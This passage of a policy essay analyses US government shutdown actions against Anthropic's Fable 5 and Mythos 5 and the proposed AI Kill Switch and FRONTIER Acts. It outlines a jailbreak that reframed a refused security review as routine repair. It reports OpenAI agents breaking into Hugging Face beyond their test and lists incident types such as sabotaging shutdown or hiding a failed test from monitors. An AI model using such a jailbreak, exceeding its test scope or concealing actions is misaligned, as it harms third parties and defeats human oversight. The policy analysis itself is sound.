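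These principles conflict less than the language of the dispute suggests. The department can decide which operations to carry out, Anthropic can decline to supply them, and the department can buy from another company. Thayer's objection would be decisive if Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off in the middle of a war, but it could not, and it offered to help with the changeover. The department did depend on Claude, as its 180-day removal period shows, but that is a reason to require long notice from suppliers and to keep a second supplier ready.

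The government needs no special justification to stop buying Claude. It can also reasonably keep Claude out of products that contractors build for it, because the same refusals could otherwise affect the military through a subcontractor's product. Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act would have been coercion, which requires clear legal authority. Hegseth's ban on unrelated private business was also coercive. Anthropic was entitled to sell to those customers, Hegseth had no statutory authority to stop it, and the ban would not have protected any military system.

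## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The Pentagon's exclusion kept Claude out of military systems. A Commerce Department order in June 2026 went much further and led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

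### From launch to shutdown

On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The framework did not yet exist when Anthropic launched its models a week later. According to *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, the agencies had until 31 July to prepare it.

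Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, the partner programme it had started with Mythos Preview. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped it spend thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

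The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak of Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan write that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's frontier models.

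Other accounts give Amazon a less active part. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report, cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked the company for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026).

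On Friday 12 June, Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met to discuss the model and then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat".

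Anthropic left both models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both were offline.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to a "foreign person" anywhere, including people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

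Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. Blocking users abroad would not have been enough, because a customer in Ohio might be a Canadian on a work visa, and employees from a dozen countries might share one American company's account. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Lutnick apparently wanted this result. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that Amodei told him that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Officials had asked Anthropic for a shutdown and, after failing to get one, used a rule about foreigners to bring it about. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked the administration to exempt British people and companies, but it refused.

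### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend and on 15 June met staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", according to his letter, as reported by Fortune (2026). Maldonado puts their number at about 100 American institutions. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because officials could choose its users.

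Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier works in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

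Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Anthropic says it was already doing some of this.

### Sacks's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a White House adviser and the administration's former AI chief, published his account of events on 13 June, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes it. Anthropic gave its own account on the night of the shutdown.

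| | Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers found | A way past the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities | A narrow technique that exposed a few minor flaws, all already known |
| How serious it was | It could make a cyberweapon usable | Other public models find the same flaws without a jailbreak |
| What the company did | Refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Disputed the finding, which it had seen only as a verbal claim and in a report it believed was the source |
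| Why the government acted | Reluctantly, because Anthropic refused | Because of a misunderstanding |

Amazon has not published its report, but Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps. She thinks defenders need this kind of help. Anthropic chose her to read the report, which is a reason for some caution, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

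Anthropic repeated the work with other models and says that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

These results suggest that Amazon's researchers got little of value from Fable, but they don't fully address the officials' concern. Anyone who removed all of Fable's safeguards would have Mythos, while jailbreaking GPT-5.5 would not give them comparable capabilities. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a harmless demonstration can still expose a serious weakness in Fable's safeguards.

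thezvi suggests an experiment that would help settle the matter. Testers would take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos could exploit and GPT-5.5 could not. They would then see whether Amazon's technique let somebody exploit it with Fable. Neither side has published such a test. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", but proof of a bypass is not proof that it unlocked everything behind the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is an accurate report of CAISI's opinion, it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account.

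Sacks is right that Anthropic kept the model online after officials asked it not to. Whether it refused a fix, as he claims, depends on which fix he means. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to every jailbreak, as The Decoder pointed out. Anthropic could block this particular technique, as the new classifier shows, but it could hardly have trained and tested a classifier in 90 minutes. It could have offered to take Fable down while it worked on a fix.

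The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told the government that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Pete Hegseth, who had excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work, publicly welcomed the order. Sacks denied that it was connected with the Pentagon dispute.

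### The legal chain

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces under that Act. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The order could cover everyone Lutnick named only if each of the following steps held.

1. BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter. An "is informed" letter tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS does not have to publish a draft rule and invite comments first. It has used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

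2. The regulation Lutnick cited covers the danger. Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, BIS can require a licence where there is a risk of use by military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied his order to foreigners of every nationality and did not identify any military-intelligence use.

3. The statute allows a temporary control on this technology. Lutnick cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which permits "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

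4. Supplying a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Under the deemed-export rule, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country has in law exported it to that person's home country. If an engineer in Seattle gives controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague at the next desk, for example, the law treats the designs as having gone to India.

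5. Answering a prompt "releases" the model's technology. Without this step, the deemed-export rule does not reach a foreigner in the United States who merely types questions into Fable.

The last step is the most doubtful. A user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights, source code or design. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because neither reveals the underlying technology. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

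Commerce's best reply is that if a copy trained on enough of the model's answers (distillation) can do much of what the model does, selling those answers gradually transfers the technology. But the regulations already treat a similar risk differently. A company that gives a foreigner in the United States a finished program has not made a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer might work out the source code from it. That engineer would have far more to work from than someone asking Fable questions.

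*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers another legal argument Commerce could use. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable told a user how to build such a tool, that answer could be controlled technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released it. This is a good argument for controlling dangerous answers, but a weaker one for a ban that also blocked harmless uses such as translating a menu, unless Commerce could show that Anthropic's safeguards failed to block the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not mention their answers or any controlled item.

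Commerce's position is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. It is weaker for users abroad, because nothing controlled leaves the server. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, whose supporters evidently thought existing export law did not clearly cover remote use.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who had the text, told Fortune that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Loveless, an export lawyer, is more sympathetic, and argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that when officials fear foreigners could obtain a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. That is a sensible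 way to use an export power, but it applies only if there was an export to stop.

The government could not easily have used other laws instead. Sanctions on Russia have used the president's emergency economic powers to restrict some cloud services, but Congress barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Commerce could have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that created a category for model weights.

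### A lawsuit without a judgment

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. The company needed the goodwill of the officials who could lift the order, and thezvi thought a lawsuit would probably end the chance of a settlement.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its product on Fable 5, sued instead, filing *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under export law. The company also argued that Fable's answers were informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

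Commerce lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The suit might have failed anyway. In an earlier export dispute, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed a company's appeal as moot (leaving nothing to decide) because the State Department had agreed to stop denying its licence applications. American courts sometimes hear a case after the harm has ended, but Legion would have had to show that the same thing was likely to happen to it again. An agency that lifts its orders within weeks can therefore keep using a doubtful power without having to defend it in court.

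### Notice, reasons, evidence, proportion and appeal

Anthropic says it got 90 minutes' notice and its customers got none. By comparison, the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop using Claude. Short notice can be right when any delay gives attackers more time, but the government then needs to provide its reasons and evidence soon afterwards.

In his letter, Lutnick cited laws about military intelligence, but the officials on the phone were worried about a jailbreak, so Anthropic could not have learned from the letter what to repair. Press accounts said that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer could have provided. Maldonado points out that even after the settlement, Commerce published no standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied it. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they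 help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. It is drafting this system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The system could give officials a common measure, but the companies writing it would be affected by the scores.

Officials gave Anthropic their evidence only verbally. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments and pointed to CAISI, but said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked whether issuing a letter without that approval was lawful. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) cites a provision of the same statute that the members read as requiring an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. They also asked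 which other models Commerce had tested, because a rule that applies to one company should have a reason that does not apply to its competitors.

The order was also broader than the danger seemed to require. Commerce could have exempted Mythos 5, since Amazon's finding concerned Fable's safeguards and members of Project Glasswing were using Mythos to repair software. It could also have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique, as companies normally do when a researcher privately reports a flaw, and ordered a shutdown only if that failed. The settlement shows that Anthropic could accept narrower measures. But export law was poorly suited to imposing them, because it controls who receives something, and officials were complaining about how well a safeguard worked.

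The broad shutdown also hurt the people it was supposed to protect. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said these centred on demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw, which security teams also use to understand and repair flaws. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could still get the same help from Kimi, which the order did not cover.

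Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only from the department that had issued the order. The limits on judicial review of export decisions also applied here. Even the lawmakers did not know who in the administration could restore access, and had to ask.

### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

In July, Kessler described the 2 June executive order as the government's current framework for releasing frontier models. When asked what would make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework.

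OpenAI had already felt some of the effect. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by 1 July the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The request delayed a general release without an export order. OpenAI may have agreed that caution was sensible, but it also knew what had happened when Anthropic said no. In June, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime."

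Under Wertheimer's test, whether this pressure is coercive depends partly on what OpenAI is entitled to. If Commerce has the legal power to restrict access to a model, and good grounds to use it, it may be warning OpenAI about a lawful consequence. If it lacks that power, it is using the fear of an unlawful order to get what it could not legally require. The question the Legion case left open therefore also bears on whether the voluntary framework is really voluntary.

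### Whether being the state is enough

The officials who stopped Fable worked for an elected government. They were not selling a competing model, so they lacked the commercial motive behind several of the developers' decisions to cut off customers. Both facts matter, but on Kant's account officials speak for everyone only while they act under law. If answering a prompt is not an export, Lutnick had no more authority than Amazon to bar foreigners in the United States from using the model.

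A lawful order could still fall short of Locke's standard. Anthropic could not have looked up how strong its safeguards had to be, and the officials who accused it also decided the case and negotiated its punishment. It makes sense for a company to find a flaw and the government to decide what to do about it, but in June the government decided before anyone independent had checked what Amazon's finding meant.

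Locke also thought rulers need an emergency power, which he called "prerogative", to act for the public good without legal direction and sometimes against the law, because legislatures are slow and cannot foresee every danger. If officials honestly feared that strangers could use Fable as they might use Mythos, they had a strong reason to stop it on a Friday evening and argue about the evidence later. Even thezvi, who thinks the jailbreak claim was nonsense, believes Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked and disputed the request afterwards.

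This excuse weakens as time passes. By 15 June Anthropic's engineers were explaining their safeguards to government specialists, so officials had less reason to keep acting on a first impression, yet they kept Fable offline for another two weeks. An emergency also cannot justify a lasting regime in which developers seek permission because they fear another letter, since by July Congress had had time to decide whether it wanted such a regime. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

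People who act in an emergency may also owe something to those they harm, as the dock case *Vincent* suggests. Legion and other customers lost a service for more than two weeks though they had done nothing wrong, and Anthropic mentions no compensation for them in its account of the settlement.

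## The AI Kill Switch Act and statutory shutdown power

The Commerce Department used an export law to stop Fable 5, and no court ruled on whether the law gave it that power. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the U.S. House written specifically for AI shutdowns, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). It would require the largest developers to maintain a working way to shut down their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it.

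OpenAI had admitted two days earlier that its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors claim that the bill addresses both that incident and the Fable 5 case, but its wording fits neither neatly. The text published by Lieu's office is dated 13 July, and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) gives the same thresholds and penalties for the bill as introduced.

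### Who must have a switch

The Act applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the technology to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test is ambiguous. If it applies to each model separately, the Act does not cover a new model until at least the following year. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so Anthropic could have launched it without meeting any of the Act's requirements. The more natural reading is that the test counts a company's total revenue from all its models above the computing threshold. Even under that reading, the Act would not cover a new developer that spent billions on training until it had sales.

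The Act also covers large companies whose products contain someone else's model. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith reads the Act as aimed at frontier developers and the first companies to build on their models. Ordinary business users would not have the access needed to stop a model. A developer that only publishes weights for download may fall outside the Act, because a download is not clearly a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism".

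These limits are only starting points, since the secretary would update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year.

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks. Also within 90 days, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring companies to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. In writing the rule, the secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving a service that depends on the model to a backup. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting a model down would be due 90 days after the rule.

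The list of actions does not include stopping a training run, so it is unclear whether the secretary could order a pause like the ones OpenAI chose for itself in August and September.

### What has to happen first

The secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

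1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a model down
2. conduct by a model that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
3. a model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
4. loss of control, meaning that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

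None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system in a controlled setting to find its faults) or other structured testing.

Only the second kind requires harm. A coding assistant that hid a failed test from the program checking its work might count as concealing an action, even if a programmer noticed within a minute. An official who wanted a reason to act against a company could easily find one.

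Yet the secretary could not act on a danger that had not produced an incident. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for empowering the government when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the text mentions credible risk only when describing the controls that companies should have. If scientists showed that a public model would teach anyone to make a dangerous virus, the secretary would have no power under the Act to order it offline until an incident occurred.

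An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

A company could face penalties of $2 million a day for violating the Act and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in each case after notice and a hearing. After 25 days at the higher rate, the penalties would total $500 million, the minimum revenue needed to meet the Act's revenue test. A minor or technical violation does not count as a breach of the Act if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

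### From the order to the court

If the secretary had used this power on Fable 5 when Lutnick's letter arrived, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic would have had 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider. Both models would have been offline in the meantime, because a petition does not suspend the order. If Anthropic had petitioned at the deadline on Sunday afternoon, the secretary's answer would have been due by Friday 19 June, and no answer by then would have counted as a refusal. Anthropic would also have had until 11 August to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order.

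Treating silence as refusal at least prevents officials from delaying a case by not answering. But the secretary would be reviewing their own order and would not have to explain a refusal. The Act also sets no deadline for the court. Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon took more than six months in the same court, and the exclusion stayed in force throughout. On that timetable, a company could lose its customers long before it won its case.

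The Act also sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, so a developer could repair the fault and still have to wait for permission to restart. The secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, but the Act sets no deadline for the report and does not require the secretary to give the company written reasons.

Only the company could appeal under the Act. A customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over Fable 5, would need another legal basis to sue, and the Act offers users no compensation. The Act also does not bar other agencies from using other laws, so Commerce could still send an export letter.

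### Public power behind private rules

One clause requires companies to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident or of "a violation of law or the terms of service". Because the clause includes the terms of service, the secretary could single out someone who had broken no law.

If a start-up broke Anthropic's ban on building competing products with Claude, for example, Anthropic could enforce its contract, negotiate or ignore the breach. Under the Act, the secretary could identify the start-up's account as a risk without a complaint from Anthropic, and a federal department would then be backing a rule that the company wrote partly to protect its own sales.

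Outside an emergency, the text requires companies to be able to suspend the accounts the secretary identifies, but doesn't say they must do so. A company that depends on the same department's goodwill might not feel free to refuse. After a covered incident, the secretary could order the suspension, but it would have to be proportionate to the incident.

Courts also enforce private contracts, but they do so at one party's request and after hearing the other. This clause requires neither a request nor a hearing. The suspended user could not petition the secretary, and the company could but would have little reason to do so for one customer.

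The danger is greatest where terms of service forbid lawful speech. Suppose a developer bans political campaigning, as a private company may. Congress could not make campaigning illegal, but an official could use the clause to single out campaigners he disliked. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech for them, so a suspended user might win in court if they learned who had asked for the suspension. Congress could avoid much of the problem by deleting the reference to terms of service, and companies would keep their contractual right to suspend users.

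### Fable 5 and Hugging Face under the Act

Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by deliberately attacking the model's safeguards, which looks like red-teaming. The red-teaming exclusion isn't limited to a developer's own tests, so it alone would probably have kept the jailbreak from being a covered incident.

Even without the exclusion, the incident would have been hard to bring under the Act. Nobody died, and Fable hid nothing from its monitors and did what its user asked. The government's best argument would be that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer never intended, which is how the Act defines losing control. If that were right, every successful jailbreak by an ordinary user would allow the secretary to consider a shutdown. The Act's examples of losing control involve models that disobey, change their safety restrictions without permission, subvert monitoring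 or get access to their own weights, so a court might well prefer a narrower reading.

The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case. It began inside OpenAI's test, but the agents then entered another company's live servers, which were not a controlled environment. The Act excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing", but does not define the second term. OpenAI could argue that the break-in was part of a structured test that went wrong. The government could reply that the Act excludes incidents that happen in a test, not everything a test causes. The government's reading seems better, since OpenAI's would protect a developer whose test harmed the people it was supposed to keep safe.

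Two more doubts remain. OpenAI had not released the experimental model involved, so the Act would not cover it if it applied only to models on sale. OpenAI had also told its agents to attack computer systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes the bill and says the system did as directed. But OpenAI told the agents to attack targets inside the test, and breaking into Hugging Face was a different goal.

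Even if the Act applied, it would have done little to stop the attack. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and the Act would have given the company until 4 August to file a report. An order could later have required OpenAI to keep the model switched off until the secretary was satisfied with the repairs. The emergency power would then have worked mainly as a veto over restarting the model, and the Act sets no test for deciding when a restart should be allowed.

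### Earlier bills and a more detailed rival

Officials and legislators had discussed this kind of power for several years. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a model at a cost of more than $100 million, a developer would have had to put in place a way to shut it down fully. The duty covered only models under the developer's control, so it excluded copies of open weights on other people's computers. The state attorney general could have sued to enforce the law, and a judge would have decided whether to order a halt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought a law that covered only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Two years later, his own panel recommended an emergency shutdown power.

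In December 2024, U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models before release. The bill's findings cited 2023 testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to the most serious risks.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Kill Switch Act's main competitor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, on the same day that the Kill Switch Act was introduced. The *FRONTIER Act* covers emergency orders in much more detail.

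| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Grounds | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
| Lifting the order | No stated conditions | The order must state conditions, and the secretary must lift it once they are met |
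| Company's first challenge | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days | Request a hearing within 10 days, decision within 30 |
| Court | D.C. Circuit, petition within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, generally only after a final order |
| Top penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, plus criminal penalties for wilful violations |

The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to an unreleased model like OpenAI's. It allows the secretary to act before anyone is hurt. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate to wait. At a hearing, the company could see the information behind the order, and the secretary would have to show that the evidence was adequate.

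The FRONTIER Act's weakness is the delay before a judge can review an order. An initial provisional order could last up to 45 days, and courts generally could not review it until a final order followed. Commerce could issue an order similar to the Fable 5 order, which lasted 18 days, lift it before any final order, and again avoid a judgment. The bill would, however, prevent the department from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

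According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act. That would stop officials from choosing whichever law had the fewest safeguards, but they could still give another reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

### Amodei's case for a power to block models

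On 10 June, one day after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic published a policy framework alongside an essay by Dario Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the proposal as a testing system like the one the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify American aircraft. The government could block the release of a model that failed its tests, or reverse a release already made.

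The comparison with aircraft helps explain why a developer might want this. Passengers cannot inspect an engine, and the manufacturer loses money if the aircraft stays on the ground. An outside body that can keep the aircraft grounded protects passengers, and also protects careful manufacturers from competitors who skip the tests. A similar body for AI would ease the worry about rivals that was behind Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

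OpenAI's framework, published eight days earlier, would require the government to evaluate models before release but would not let the evaluator block a release. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A slow regulator could therefore delay a safe model under Anthropic's plan but not under OpenAI's.

By November, Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill with a stronger check on shutdown power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, near and as large as the FRONTIER Act requires, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's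 control.

After its experience with Commerce and the Pentagon, Anthropic had an obvious interest in making shutdowns harder to order, but of these designs, its draft comes closest to meeting Locke's requirement of an impartial judge. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so going to one first need not be slow. Weighing the technical evidence would be harder for a judge, because the government and the company might disagree about what a jailbreak proves.

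### Abuse, capacity and open weights

The strongest reason to hesitate is that officials might use the power against companies they dislike. Hegseth used a law about supply chain risks against Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary would have to consult two other officials, but all three serve the same president. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary of commerce overrule the department's own under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary also appoints. Romney's bill would have given his new office a leader confirmed by the Senate and staff with expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. That leader could still give in to the White House, but would have more standing to refuse.

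This danger exists even without a new law, because officials have already used older laws to get the same result. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argues that doing so without due process for the company is a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible. Maldonado adds that companies may report fewer weaknesses if the government responds with a recall. These are good arguments for a statute that replaces improvised powers, but they give less support to the Kill Switch Act, which would add a new power and leave the old ones in place.

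Thierer, in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), doubts that the government could use the Act quickly enough to help in an emergency. The timing of the July attack supports him. But his objection applies much more to the government's order than to companies' duty to maintain a switch. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy organisation, in which 86% of voters supported requiring such a switch, though that is different from supporting a cabinet secretary's right to use it.

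Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. But without a law, competition has not always raised standards, as Anthropic's abandoned promise shows.

Officials would also need to understand what they were shutting down. Khan notes that the government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons, but lacks the access to models, testing methods and specialist staff that an evaluation needs. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, one of the Act's four grounds for an order. The Act gives CISA the work of evaluation but authorises no money for it. Khan thinks that, with only about five frontier developers to examine, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, provided Congress paid for it.

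No American statute can recall open weights. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover altered versions of a model and later models trained substantially on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded a copy could keep using it.

Maldonado would make officials show, before restricting an American hosted model, that the same capability was not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. Anthropic made that argument about Fable 5 when it found the same flaws using Kimi. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if they can find it "from a source other than a foundation model". Because Kimi is a foundation model, Anthropic could not have relied on it to qualify for the exception,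 although it could have argued separately that Fable's help was already public. Maldonado's condition makes more sense when a free model is as capable as the hosted one. If the hosted model is somewhat better, officials could reasonably want to restrict it to slow an attacker down, even if only for a few months.

### Prospects in Congress

Neither bill was law in early December 2026. On 26 November the Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped Congress would pass it before the session ended on 3 January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined AI package. Any bill that does not pass by 3 January will have to start again.

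The two sets of sponsors disagree about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Lieu says he would reject a bill that prevented states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws. A week later she had not released the text, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would support the revision.

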